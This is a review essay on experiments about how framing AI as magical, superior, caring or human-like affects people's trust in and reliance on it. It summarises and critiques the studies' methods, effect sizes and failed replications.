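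Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", but the link has more ordinary explanations. Some people give everything high ratings. Each participant also received either all favourable or all unfavourable predictions, and someone who expects to invest well will find good news plausible whatever its source. Participants who received unfavourable predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid than those who received favourable ones, a much larger difference than the one for paranormal belief. Participants also distinguished between AI and astrology, rating the astrological prediction 0.66 points less valid on average.

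Lee and colleagues expected analytic thinkers to find AI more credible than astrology. They measured analytic thinking by combining a short reasoning test with a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, and found no clear effect. Each extra point on the combined score was associated with a validity rating 0.13 points higher for the invented AI prediction, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.26.

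Familiarity with AI, astrology and personality psychology made no clear difference to perceived validity either. Lee and colleagues asked people to rate their own familiarity, which is a much weaker measure of knowledge than a test, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Tully and colleagues' results.

Lee and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring overtrust than Tully and colleagues' work because all the predictions were fictitious, so nobody had good grounds for believing them. But the participants had no chance to find that out, and their ratings measure belief, not whether superstitious people would risk more money on an AI's prediction. Lee and colleagues also measured paranormal belief rather than changing it, so they can't show that it causes people to believe AI.

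### AI and the laws of nature

An experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether AI seems to operate outside the laws of nature. It randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in AI or three in other sciences. For example, the AI group read about ChatGPT, and the other group read about a brain area that helps produce sign language. The two groups found the advances about equally impressive, but the AI group associated them much less with laws of nature (b = −1.56, 95% confidence interval −1.71 to −1.41).

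Participants may have seen AI as supernatural, or they may only have meant that ChatGPT is a manufactured product while the brain is part of nature. A passage about new accounting software might have received equally low ratings. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that being associated with laws of nature is different from being constrained by them. They avoided asking whether AI was godlike because the question could have influenced answers about religion, their main interest. People who read about AI reported less religious conviction than those who read about other sciences (b = −0.71).

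In a supplementary study, 76 business executives believed more strongly after a day-long seminar on AI that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature and gives them "superhuman" abilities. Learning about AI therefore doesn't always reduce wonder. A seminar that demonstrates what AI can do might increase it, even if a lesson on how AI works would reduce it. However, the executives attributed these powers to humans who use automation, and a person can believe that without thinking AI is always right. Neither study measured reliance.

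### Thinking about God

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations on subjects including food, entertainment, mutual funds and dental procedures.

Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are fallible and so makes human advice less appealing. If so, awe at something other than AI could still make AI advice more appealing by comparison. They also tested whether people accept AI because it is mysterious, as God is, and found no support for this. That result counts against one version of Campolo and Crawford's idea that mystery adds to AI's prestige.

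The main effect did not replicate. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five online experiments. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the replication effect sizes as r = 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for Studies 1, 2a, 2b and 3. The largest corresponds to a difference of only about 0.06 standard deviations between the groups. None of the five effects, including the one in Study 5, differed significantly from zero. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not identify why their results differed from the original ones.

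*Reply to Moore et al* (Karataş and Cutright, 2024) suggests that whether the effect appears might depend on how well participants follow the instructions and what they already think of AI. The first factor is plausible, since people in online studies often rush through tasks. But analyzing only the participants who followed the instructions can undo the benefit of random assignment, because people willing to spend time thinking about God may differ from those willing to do the control task. If the second factor matters, the effect is narrower than the original article's title suggests.

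*How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* tested the proposed mechanism in two studies in Japan. Participants wrote about either God or their daily activities, then evaluated AI-generated art and made investment decisions. Writing about God made them feel smaller, but it didn't change how imperfect they thought humans were or how much they preferred AI. The mechanism therefore seems to have failed at its second step, from feeling small to seeing humans as imperfect. However, with 168 and 120 participants, the studies could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations or more.

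Research on religious priming gives further reason for caution. Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported nine studies, all with statistically significant results, in which reminders of God made people take more risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two preregistered replications with 1,104 participants in total, and neither reproduced the effect.

Karataş and Cutright's article also included data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of robo-advisers, which are automated investment services. Moore and colleagues' replications don't address that evidence, but it is observational, so other differences between religious and less religious people could explain it.

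### Religious people and AI advice

Being religious is different from having just thought about God, and surveys of religious people give mixed results. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and found that the more religious people were, the more often they sought moral advice from chatbots. But *God or the Machine?*, which surveyed 1,021 people in Chile and 411 religious Americans, linked religiosity to negative attitudes towards AI. Jackson and colleagues also report that religious people were less favourable to automation than non-religious people, in the United States and around the world.

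These findings may all be correct, because a person can dislike AI and still consult it. In Tully and colleagues' fifth study, people with lower AI literacy were both more afraid of AI and more receptive to it.

Zheng and colleagues considered several reasons why religion might make people receptive, including a tendency to see minds in things and the resemblance between a chatbot and an all-knowing, invisible deity. The best-supported explanation was that religious people sought more moral advice in general, including from sources unrelated to religion or AI. A belief that chatbots were trustworthy authorities on morality played a secondary role.

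Frequent use of a chatbot may therefore be weak evidence that someone defers to it. A person who asks a chatbot, a sister and two friends has more chances to discover that the chatbot's advice is bad than someone who asks only the chatbot. Zheng and colleagues measured how often people sought advice, not whether they followed it.

### Testing awe directly

In *Research suggests thinking about God makes people more likely to trust AI* (2023), Cutright suggests that "other awe-inducing stimuli" might also make consumers more open to AI's recommendations. The failed replications by Moore and colleagues make this less likely, but they tested reminders of God, not awe in general.

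Awe may not have one consistent effect. Ahmmad, Harrold and colleagues (2024) found in *The effects of awe-eliciting experiences on consumers' aversion to choice ambiguity* that awe makes people feel both small and part of something bigger than themselves, and that these feelings play distinct roles in consumers' choices. They didn't study AI, but if feeling small made people doubt their own judgement, they might defer to a machine, whereas feeling part of something bigger need not have that effect. Awe at the AI itself could have a different effect. Someone astonished by a chatbot might stop checking its answers, or might examine them more closely to find out how it works.

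No known experiment makes AI seem magical, or induces awe, and then counts how many of the AI's errors people accept. Researchers could run one using a fake mind-reading machine that secretly relies on a conjuring trick. They could present the machine to one group as an inexplicable marvel and to another as ordinary statistical software, then give both groups the same advice from it, some of it wrong. Both groups would have to expect the advice to be equally accurate, because a machine that can apparently read minds also seems very capable, and people might follow its advice for that reason alone.

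## Claims of superior capability

Researchers can test the effects of calling an AI capable more easily than the effects of calling it magical, because they can change a model's advertised accuracy or name without changing the model. Such experiments show that claims of superior capability change what people expect of an AI and sometimes how closely they follow it. Whether this makes their work worse depends largely on the task.

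### The same model under different names

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 American online workers do three tasks with a chatbot. Each person first saw a page introducing the model, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to other models from the same company. The page was often false, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5, or the reverse.

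The six models came from OpenAI's GPT family and Anthropic's Claude family, and public benchmarks placed each at the bottom, middle or top of its family. Morabito and colleagues paired every model with every description in its family and randomly assigned nine people to each of the 18 combinations. The description oversold the model for 54 people, undersold it for 54, and was accurate for 54. Because a top model can't be oversold and a bottom one can't be undersold, people with oversold models were using weaker models on average, which complicates every comparison made after they started work.

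Before using the model, participants rated its intelligence on a seven-point scale between pairs of words such as "foolish" and "sensible". Oversold models averaged 5.46 and undersold ones 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. The gap was smaller, at 0.43 standard deviations, on a second questionnaire about how useful and easy to use people expected the model to be.

Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling. People who read an accurate description gave an average rating of 5.33, only 0.13 points below the oversold group but 0.54 above the undersold group. Perhaps most participants already expected a chatbot to be intelligent, so praise had little room to raise their opinion. The groups were small, though, so the asymmetry could be due to chance.

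One sentence in the paper's description of its procedure puts these questionnaires before the description of the AI, in which case that description couldn't have caused the gap. The sentence is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper treats the ratings as a response to the description, and chance would seldom produce such a large difference between randomly assigned groups (p = 0.0009).

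After the three tasks, people's ratings fell for oversold models and rose for undersold ones. The gap narrowed but didn't close, although Morabito and colleagues don't report how much of it remained. Part of the narrowing must be due to the models themselves, since the oversold ones really were weaker. But even after adjustment for the model's true rank, ratings fell further the more the page had exaggerated the model's capability.

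The quality of people's work did not predict how their ratings changed (β = −0.01 on one questionnaire and 0.11 on the other, neither significant). Their ratings rose if the model had met their expectations (β = 0.47 and 0.50) and if they had become more confident in doing the tasks with it (β = 0.47 and 0.36). The first link is not very surprising, because people who have just said that a chatbot fell short will probably also rate it lower. Still, the ratings reflected something other than the quality of the work, which is also a problem for leaderboards that rank models by users' votes.

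The description had about the same effect on frequent and infrequent chatbot users, although 162 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### Copying from an oversold model

Participants had three tasks: getting the chatbot to reproduce a picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms, such as "Prolific Users Get Tired" for PUGT. The description clearly changed how people worked only in the acronym task. There, the oversold group sent more, shorter messages and waited less between them than the undersold group, which more often built on what the chatbot had just suggested.

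The closest thing to a measure of reliance was how much of the chatbot's wording people kept. Morabito and colleagues compared each submission with the most similar chatbot message and scored the similarity from 0 to 1, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. For acronyms, the average was 0.32 in the oversold group and 0.17 in the undersold group (p = .001). People who had read an accurate description averaged 0.15, so the difference on this measure came from overselling.

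The oversold group's weaker models are unlikely to explain the result. If weaker models led to more copying, the group given accurate descriptions should have fallen between the other two, since its models were of middling strength on average, but it copied least.

The result shows more reliance but not overreliance, because a joke has no right answer and someone who expects a chatbot to be funny may reasonably keep its jokes. In the job application task, similarity to the chatbot's draft was close to its maximum regardless of which description people had read. Most people submitted the draft with few changes, so a grand description could do little to increase copying.

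GPT-5 then graded all the work. Each step up in the model's true rank raised the grade by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006), while the description had no significant effect (β = 0.14, p = 0.276). Those figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.11 to +0.38 for the effect of replacing an accurate description with an inflated one. Overselling is therefore unlikely to have lowered the grades much and may have raised them.

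The grades were a rough measure. For acronyms, GPT-5's scores correlated at only 0.16 with the average of three human raters, who also agreed little with each other (0.23). The grading criteria didn't cover whether statements were true. One job application that received full marks claimed 95% customer retention and "six straight quarters" above quota, neither of which had any basis in the job description. The applicant was fictional, so this misled nobody. But if a real applicant trusted a chatbot enough to send such a letter without checking it, the grades wouldn't reflect the mistake.

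The experiment has other limits. It lasted a single session, so it can't show whether the gap in ratings would disappear after a week of use. The acronym task always came last, so people may have copied more because they had been working longer, not because the task was open-ended. Morabito and colleagues also tracked 17 aspects of behaviour on each task without correcting their p-values for the number of tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models are also now old, and the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are from 2025.

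### AI that did nothing

Earlier experiments advertised an AI that did not exist. They worked like placebo trials, in which any benefit from a sugar pill must come from the patient's expectations.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to unscramble words and told some of them that a system would adjust the difficulty to suit them, although it never did. They recruited 369 people for the first experiment and analysed data from 255, mainly because many of the others had misunderstood the instructions. Some participants read that the puzzles would become easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. Others read that an AI would detect their stress through a webcam, and a control group expected no adjustment.

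Only people who thought the system would respond to their mistakes had significantly higher expectations of their own performance than the control group. This doesn't fit well with Campolo and Crawford's idea that mystery adds to AI's prestige, because the webcam system was more mysterious, though the webcam result was inconclusive (p = .086). Neither description significantly changed performance. The control group solved 70.6% of the puzzles, the mistake-based group 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%.

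In the second experiment, which recruited 100 people and analysed 75, everyone worked both with and without the imaginary webcam AI. They expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24.5 with it and 24.3 without it. Believing in the AI made their forecasts more accurate on average, because they had underestimated what they could do alone. But they expected the AI to add about three puzzles, and it added practically none. They still gave the AI condition better ratings afterwards.

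Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected a larger benefit tended to do better with the supposed AI than without it (r = .28). This correlation doesn't show that optimism helped them, because a participant who was tiring by the second half might have expected to do worse and then done so.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether describing an AI negatively would have the opposite effect. They attached electrodes to participants' fingers and asked them to identify letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. An AI was supposedly using the electrodes to adjust the pace. Some participants read that the AI was "cutting-edge" and "reliable", and others that it was "unreliable" and had made earlier users perform worse.

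The 64 people in the analysis expected to do better with the AI switched on, and the negative description didn't detectably lower their expectations. When they thought it was on, they responded slightly faster (604 milliseconds instead of 611) and got 90.1% of the letters right instead of 89.4%. But only 27 of them later said they had fully believed in the system.

In a follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those people expected the AI to give them only about three extra correct answers out of 200, compared with about 20 in the other group, though they were still slightly optimistic about their overall performance. The negative description may therefore have seemed to have no effect in the original study partly because some participants had not taken it in. That could also explain why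 underselling the AI did work for Morabito and colleagues, who made every participant pass a check on the description.

The newest sham experiment supports the effect on expectations but provides little evidence of other effects. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them that AI would help steer it for part of the session. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. The students' speed, errors, reported workload and usability ratings didn't change significantly. In interviews, however, several described the supposed AI version as smoother or faster, and nobody suspected a trick. With 28 people, the experiment could reliably detect only medium or larger effects.

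None of these imaginary systems gave advice, so participants had no wrong answers to accept. Von Felten and colleagues mention an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed people's perceptions but not how they used its advice. A sham can also do harm by persuading people to stop doing something themselves because they think a machine is doing it. An optimistic name for a driver-assistance system might have that effect.

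### Claims about motives

A flattering description of an AI may make it seem more capable without mentioning ability. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, told people that a chatbot had caring, manipulative or no motives, then had them all talk to the same chatbot. People who thought it cared found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. Zewe's MIT News article, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, reports that the chatbot offered mental health support and that the descriptions also changed how people talked to it.

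Everett and colleagues separate trust in a system's morality from trust in its performance, but this result suggests that praising a system for one can raise trust in both. The causal evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison groups people by what they came to believe rather than what the researchers had told them. Someone inclined to like chatbots might have both accepted the caring description and rated the chatbot highly. The study also measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether anyone followed bad advice.

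Information about an AI's character can make people rely on it less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), some participants were given an overview of an AI's supposed values before writing with its help. This reduced their reliance on it, as the researchers had predicted. A list of values may remind users that the AI could be on someone else's side, unlike a caring motive, which suggests that it is on theirs.

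Descriptions of this kind can also fail to change how people see an AI. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), 46 people received an introduction that presented an AI as either having or lacking a mind. Which introduction they received had no significant effect on their first impressions of the AI (p = .75). An experiment that finds no effect of a description on reliance therefore needs to check whether the description changed people's beliefs.

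### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) measured how often people followed a program's predictions after being told how accurate it was. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether one person in each of 40 real speed dates would want to see the other again. They gave an answer, saw the program's prediction and could then change their answer.

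Some participants read that the program had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others received no figure. All participants saw the same predictions, 80% of which were correct. The stated accuracies were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four programs that achieved them on a larger set of data and then chosen 40 dates for which all four made the same prediction.

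People who read that the program was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than other participants did. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as stating none. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched, and its effect was just as large among participants who earned ten cents for each correct answer.

Halfway through the experiment, participants learned their own score and the program's. After that, the program's stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching. As in Morabito and colleagues' experiment, people revised their first impression but didn't abandon it.

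The effect of an accuracy claim depended on the program's actual record. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the program was right on either 55% or 100% of the dates. Among people who saw a perfect record, those who had read a claim of 90% accuracy went on switching more often than those who had read 60%. Among people who saw a record of 55%, the difference was no longer significant. But a third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared claims of 50% and 90%, and the higher claim still increased switching after a record of 55%.

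The second experiment also comes close to showing overreliance. Before the feedback, people who had read that the program was 90% accurate were more willing to follow it, although it was right on only 55% of the dates they saw, little better than chance. But they had no way of knowing this, and the experiment measured how often they switched their answers, not how many right answers they gave up.

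Yin and colleagues also found that people tended to trust the program more after learning that it had scored higher than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. An exaggerated claim may therefore lead people to trust a program less than they would have based on its real performance alone.

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally influenced people's willingness to follow it more than its displayed confidence did.

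Many people follow a program too little even when its stated accuracy is high. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) note that people in the speed-dating experiment agreed with the program about 75% of the time when they saw no accuracy figure, and only about 80% of the time when the figure was 90% or 95%. They suspected that people didn't understand what the percentages implied, so they used analogies to explain a program's accuracy in two experiments on loan decisions, with 281 and 248 people. The analogies did not make reliance more appropriate. He and colleagues now think that people probably overestimate their own skill. If so, an inflated claim about a program might sometimes offset a user's overconfidence.

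Studies of advice-taking have tested verbal praise of AI less than claims stated as percentages. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), one group received favourable instructions about an AI that sometimes declined to give advice. Before the AI first declined, people in this group who saw themselves as experts accepted its advice 3.9 percentage points more often than their counterparts in the control group (p = 0.784). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −24 to +32 points, so the experiment could have missed even a large effect. The instructions also didn't measurably raise participants' confidence in the AI.

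### When an inflated claim costs accuracy

Morabito and colleagues found that their false descriptions changed impressions and behaviour but not the quality of the work. They suggest this is because a chatbot produces most of the output in joint work, whether or not people trust it. When people only take advice, whether they are right depends on whether they accept the answer.

The effect on advice-taking is simple to calculate for questions with two possible answers. Let h be the person's accuracy alone, a the AI's accuracy, and s the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. If they switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, then:

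final accuracy = h + s(a − h)

Whenever the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Switching to the AI's answer fixes the questions that only the AI got right and introduces errors on those that only the person got right, so the net change in accuracy is a − h, the AI's accuracy minus the person's.

Suppose a user is right 70% of the time, and an inflated claim raises the rate at which they choose the AI's answer over their own (s) from 0.3 to 0.5. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the user's accuracy rises from 73% to 75%. If the AI is right only 55% of the time, the user's accuracy falls from 65.5% to 62.5%. Accuracy will be lower than these figures if the claim also makes people check less carefully.

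The same reasoning may explain the acronym results. People with oversold chatbots kept more of the chatbot's wording, but their jokes earned similar grades, as would be expected if the words people wrote themselves were, on average, about as funny as the ones they replaced. In the job applications, nearly everyone kept the chatbot's draft, so there was little difference in reliance to affect the grades.

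Much real work combines the two situations. A programmer who writes software with an AI also decides, line by line, whether to accept its suggestions. A chatbot can also defend a suggestion when the user questions it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises research in which such conversations led to more appropriate reliance than fixed explanations did, and other research in which they led to overreliance when the AI was wrong.

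As AI systems improve, they will outperform their users on more tasks, so a description that persuades people to follow them more often will increasingly help on average. The exceptions are tasks where the user still knows better, such as when an applicant checks a letter about their own career.

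## Describing AI as a person

A company can call its AI an assistant, friend or colleague without claiming that it is accurate. But *From tools to thieves* found that people who picture AI as a "friend" or "assistant" trust it more. The metaphor may raise their trust, but people who already trust AI may also choose friendlier metaphors. Trust also doesn't always rise with human-likeness, since men in the same survey trusted AI more than other participants did but used less human-like metaphors.

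Experiments that change only how an AI is described can show whether the description affects trust. They don't measure the effect of a chatbot joking, sympathising or otherwise behaving like a person, which may be stronger.

### Choosing between imagined products

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) used short pitches for 16 fictitious products, arranged in eight pairs of similar products, such as two military drones or two tools for diagnosing illness. Each pitch had a human-like version and a plainer one. The human-like versions each used one of four kinds of language, presenting the product as something that thinks, acts on its own, has biological parts or converses. For example, a restaurant app "understands your dining preferences" in the human-like version and "creates a model of your dining inclinations" in the plainer one. Judy, a system for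 advising jurors, had a "brain" with "digital neurons" in the human-like version and a processor with algorithms in the plainer one.

Across two studies, 954 people saw all eight pairs. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had its human-like pitch and the other had its plain pitch. Participants in the first study picked both the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use and the one they thought would give its users better output. Those in the second study made only one of these choices.

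Overall, the human-like language made almost no difference. People chose the product with the human-like pitch 51.0% of the time when they considered their own trust (2,544 of 4,985 choices) and 50.9% when they considered output quality. If the choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure would be about 49.6% to 52.4%, so any average preference is small.

The one apparent exception was in the first study, where people preferred products described as thinking, choosing them 56.5% of the time for their own use and 55% for the products' output. These four products recommended restaurants or stocks, or helped with personal finances or email. In the second study, Inie and colleagues instead described AI tutors and shopping apps as thinking, and the preference disappeared (49.8% and 50.9%). They described the original four products as acting on their own, and people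 still chose the human-like versions 55% of the time for their own use, though only 49.9% for the products' output. The preference in the first study may therefore have had more to do with those four products than with the language of thinking.

Age also had a weak association with people's choices (p = .048), but the clearest differences were between very small groups. The 26 people aged 61 to 65 leaned towards human-like descriptions, while the 37 people aged 66 or over leaned away from them. Inie and colleagues ran many tests, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

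### What a forced choice can miss

The two products in each pair did different jobs, and participants often chose between them on that basis. In the first study, about 81% of participants preferred a meal-planning app to one that restocked socks and underwear, so the wording could have swayed only a few of them. One participant chose the restaurant app over the stockbroker because it involved "lower stakes". Others distrusted both products but had to pick one.

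A forced choice shows which of two products someone trusts more, not how much they trust either. Someone who thinks both are dreadful can give the same answer as someone who thinks both are excellent. If reading about one app that "understands" made people trust AI more in general, they would trust both products more and their choice might not change. The participants also saw no output, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would accept a product's mistakes.

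Another problem is that the plain pitches still contained some human-like language. A self-driving truck "never gets tired or distracted" in both versions of its pitch. Some plain pitches also hid the fact that the product was AI. The email assistant's plain pitch replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and one person who chose it said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another participant expected a legal program to be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, but the pitch had only renamed them "weighted networks". Technical descriptions can therefore cause misplaced trust too, which might have offset some of the effect of the human-like language.

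### Companions, tools and machines

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested longer descriptions of real technology. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained that a model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips for writing requests. The companion video compared talking to a model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and called models "social and intelligent beings". All three had the same narrator and similar sections on how models learn from data.

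In the first study, in November 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possessed each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physiological ones. The effect remained after excluding the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

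Believing more strongly that the models have minds did not lead to more trust. When asked whether they trusted the results from language models, viewers of the companion video averaged 4.31 out of 7 and viewers of the tool video 4.77, with the other two groups in between. The tool video may have increased trust by showing people how to get useful answers. The companion video ended by advising viewers to learn "when we can trust them", which may have made them slightly more cautious. Someone can also believe that a chatbot has something like feelings without thinking that its answers are accurate.

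### Following the model's answers

Chen and colleagues' second study, in August 2025, measured the behaviour of 604 people who used chatbots no more than about twice a week. Participants watched the same videos, or none, and answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether cockroaches or moon jellyfish went to space first. Each question came with an answer and explanation from "Theta", a fictional language model whose responses GPT-4o had written in advance.

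Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with a self-contradictory explanation. For example, Theta answered that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then stated that the Jamaican government had completely banned diving there, then mentioned tour companies that offered dives.

The companion video again raised people's belief in the models' mental capacities, but agreement with Theta was almost the same in every group:

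| Video | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

Each group made about 1,200 decisions, enough to make it unlikely that the companion video raised agreement by much more than five percentage points. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

One would also expect a smaller effect. Across all the groups, people who attributed more cognitive capacity to language models agreed with Theta more often (β = 0.163, p = .010), while belief in emotional capacities had no clear link with agreement. In the first study, the companion video raised the cognitive rating by about half a point. If the link between that rating and agreement is causal, an increase of that size would raise agreement by only about 1.6 percentage points. Agreement in the companion group was about 1.5 percentage points above the average of the other three groups,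 which is equally consistent with a tiny effect and with no effect.

Using a model may also weaken the impression that a video leaves. Half of the participants rated the models' capacities before answering the questions, and half rated them after. Among viewers of the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta rated cognitive capacities 5.41 on average, compared with 5.83 among those who had not. The difference was only just significant (p = .042) and came from an exploratory analysis. Theta was also much less reliable than most chatbots, so a better model might not have had this effect.

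### Answers that contradict themselves

The videos did make a difference when Theta contradicted itself. Participants overall agreed with 85% of its coherent responses and 62% of its contradictory ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%. These figures imply averages of about 84% and 64% for the other three groups. Viewers of the machine video therefore followed contradictory responses less often than other people did and coherent ones at least as often, so their overall agreement hardly changed.

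The sensitivity measure d' can express the same result if it compares coherent with contradictory responses instead of right with wrong ones. d' is then about 0.96 for the machine group and 0.65 for the others.

This is evidence about error detection because readers can find a contradiction without already knowing the answer. Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write contradictions that a careful reader would probably catch and a skimmer would miss. Viewers of the machine video may have read more carefully, or they may have noticed as many contradictions as everyone else but taken them more seriously. Agreement rates don't show which explanation is right.

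However, rejecting every contradictory response would have lost people as many correct answers as it gained, because half of those responses gave the correct answer. Across all the groups, people were right about 45% of the time, whether Theta's response was coherent or contradictory. This was below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the questions had surprising answers. People agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, although this difference was not quite significant (p = .056). The machine group's scepticism would be more useful outside the experiment if real chatbots contradict themselves more often when they are wrong.

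The machine group's agreement fell more sharply for contradictory responses than the no-video group's did (p = .004), and Chen and colleagues report no corresponding increase in acceptance among viewers of the companion video. The plain description seems to have helped people, while the human-like one did no detectable harm. Without the no-video group, a gap between the machine and companion groups could have looked like harm from the human-like description.

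It isn't certain that the word "machine" or the absence of human-like language made the difference. The machine video also explained that a model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one of the most likely, which may have prepared viewers for a response that contradicted itself. It even used some human-like terms, such as "learned" and "pay attention". If the explanation mattered more than the vocabulary, renaming a chatbot a "text predictor" would achieve little. Either way, the video had its effect without explicitly warning that models make mistakes.

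### A name, a face and a history

Some experiments use much smaller cues. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) had 750 people from the United States and Britain act as recruiters. They read business-school graduates' grades and work experience and decided whom to interview, with recommendations from a statistical model that was 83% accurate. For one group, the model was called Maya, pictured as a woman in a photograph, and referred to as "she". For another, it was called ZAX-D2, pictured as a humanoid robot, and referred to as "it". A control group saw only the term "AI".

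The experiment also varied the wording of the model's predictions. Some participants read that a candidate had a "46% probability of success", others that the same candidate had a "54% probability of failure", and others saw both figures. This wording describes the candidate rather than the AI, so it is unrelated to superlative framing. It had no significant effect on how often participants followed the model.

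Presenting the AI as Maya may have made people slightly less compliant. Among the 360 participants who passed both attention checks, those in the Maya group agreed with the model about four percentage points less often than those in the control group. But this difference was not statistically significant (p = .099), and neither was the effect of the AI's identity in the full sample (p = .226). More than half of the participants failed at least one check, so the result depends heavily on whether they are included.

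Sánchez Olszewski had expected the opposite, partly because an earlier experiment by Pak and colleagues found that people trusted a diabetes app more when it displayed a picture of a doctor than when it displayed gears. The results may differ because a doctor's picture suggests medical expertise, whereas Maya's photograph didn't suggest any profession. If so, the doctor's picture increased trust by making the app look qualified, not by making it look human. Sánchez Olszewski also didn't ask whether participants found Maya more human-like than the plain "AI", so they may simply have disliked the photograph.

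The experiment can't show whether Maya affected overreliance, because it measured only agreement with the model. The data included whether each candidate had found a job, so the analysis could have counted how often people followed the model when it was wrong.

*The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) used a longer text and did not show a face. The study randomly assigned 280 Italians to read a "human-centred" account of AI, a technical account or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then imagined using AI for six purposes in medicine, insurance and personal relationships, and rated how much they would trust it and how willing they would be to follow it.

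Neither the human-centred nor the technical text about AI significantly changed trust compared with the recipe. Average willingness to follow the AI was 4.25 out of 7 after the human-centred text, 4.51 after the technical one and 4.30 after the recipe. Those averages imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.30 to +0.20 for the difference between the human-centred text and the recipe, so the human-centred text is unlikely to have made people much more willing to follow the AI.

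But the human-centred text was a history of AI's development, and the technical one described how well AI performs on language and reasoning tasks. Neither presented AI as a friend or a colleague. The null result is therefore better evidence about general background reading than about describing AI as a person. The AI's purpose affected trust far more than what people had read. Participants trusted it least with personal relationships and most with insurance, much as Inie and colleagues' participants cared more about what a product was for than how it was described.

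Guidi and colleagues' texts and Chen and colleagues' videos described AI in general, not the particular system that people then judged. People might react more strongly to a description of the system they are judging.

### An AI "employee"

The most worrying results in this group come from an experiment that presented AI to managers as an employee. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers led by Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals review the same work, which contained errors. The researchers attributed it to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". According to Success, participants had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could.

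BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee rather than a tool. The time limit on the review makes the cause harder to identify, because the managers may have read less carefully or got through fewer documents.

Managers missed more errors when AI was described as an employee, but overtrust may not be the reason. Rework reports that this description lowered trust in workplace AI by about 10%, so a trust questionnaire alone would have suggested that it made managers more cautious.

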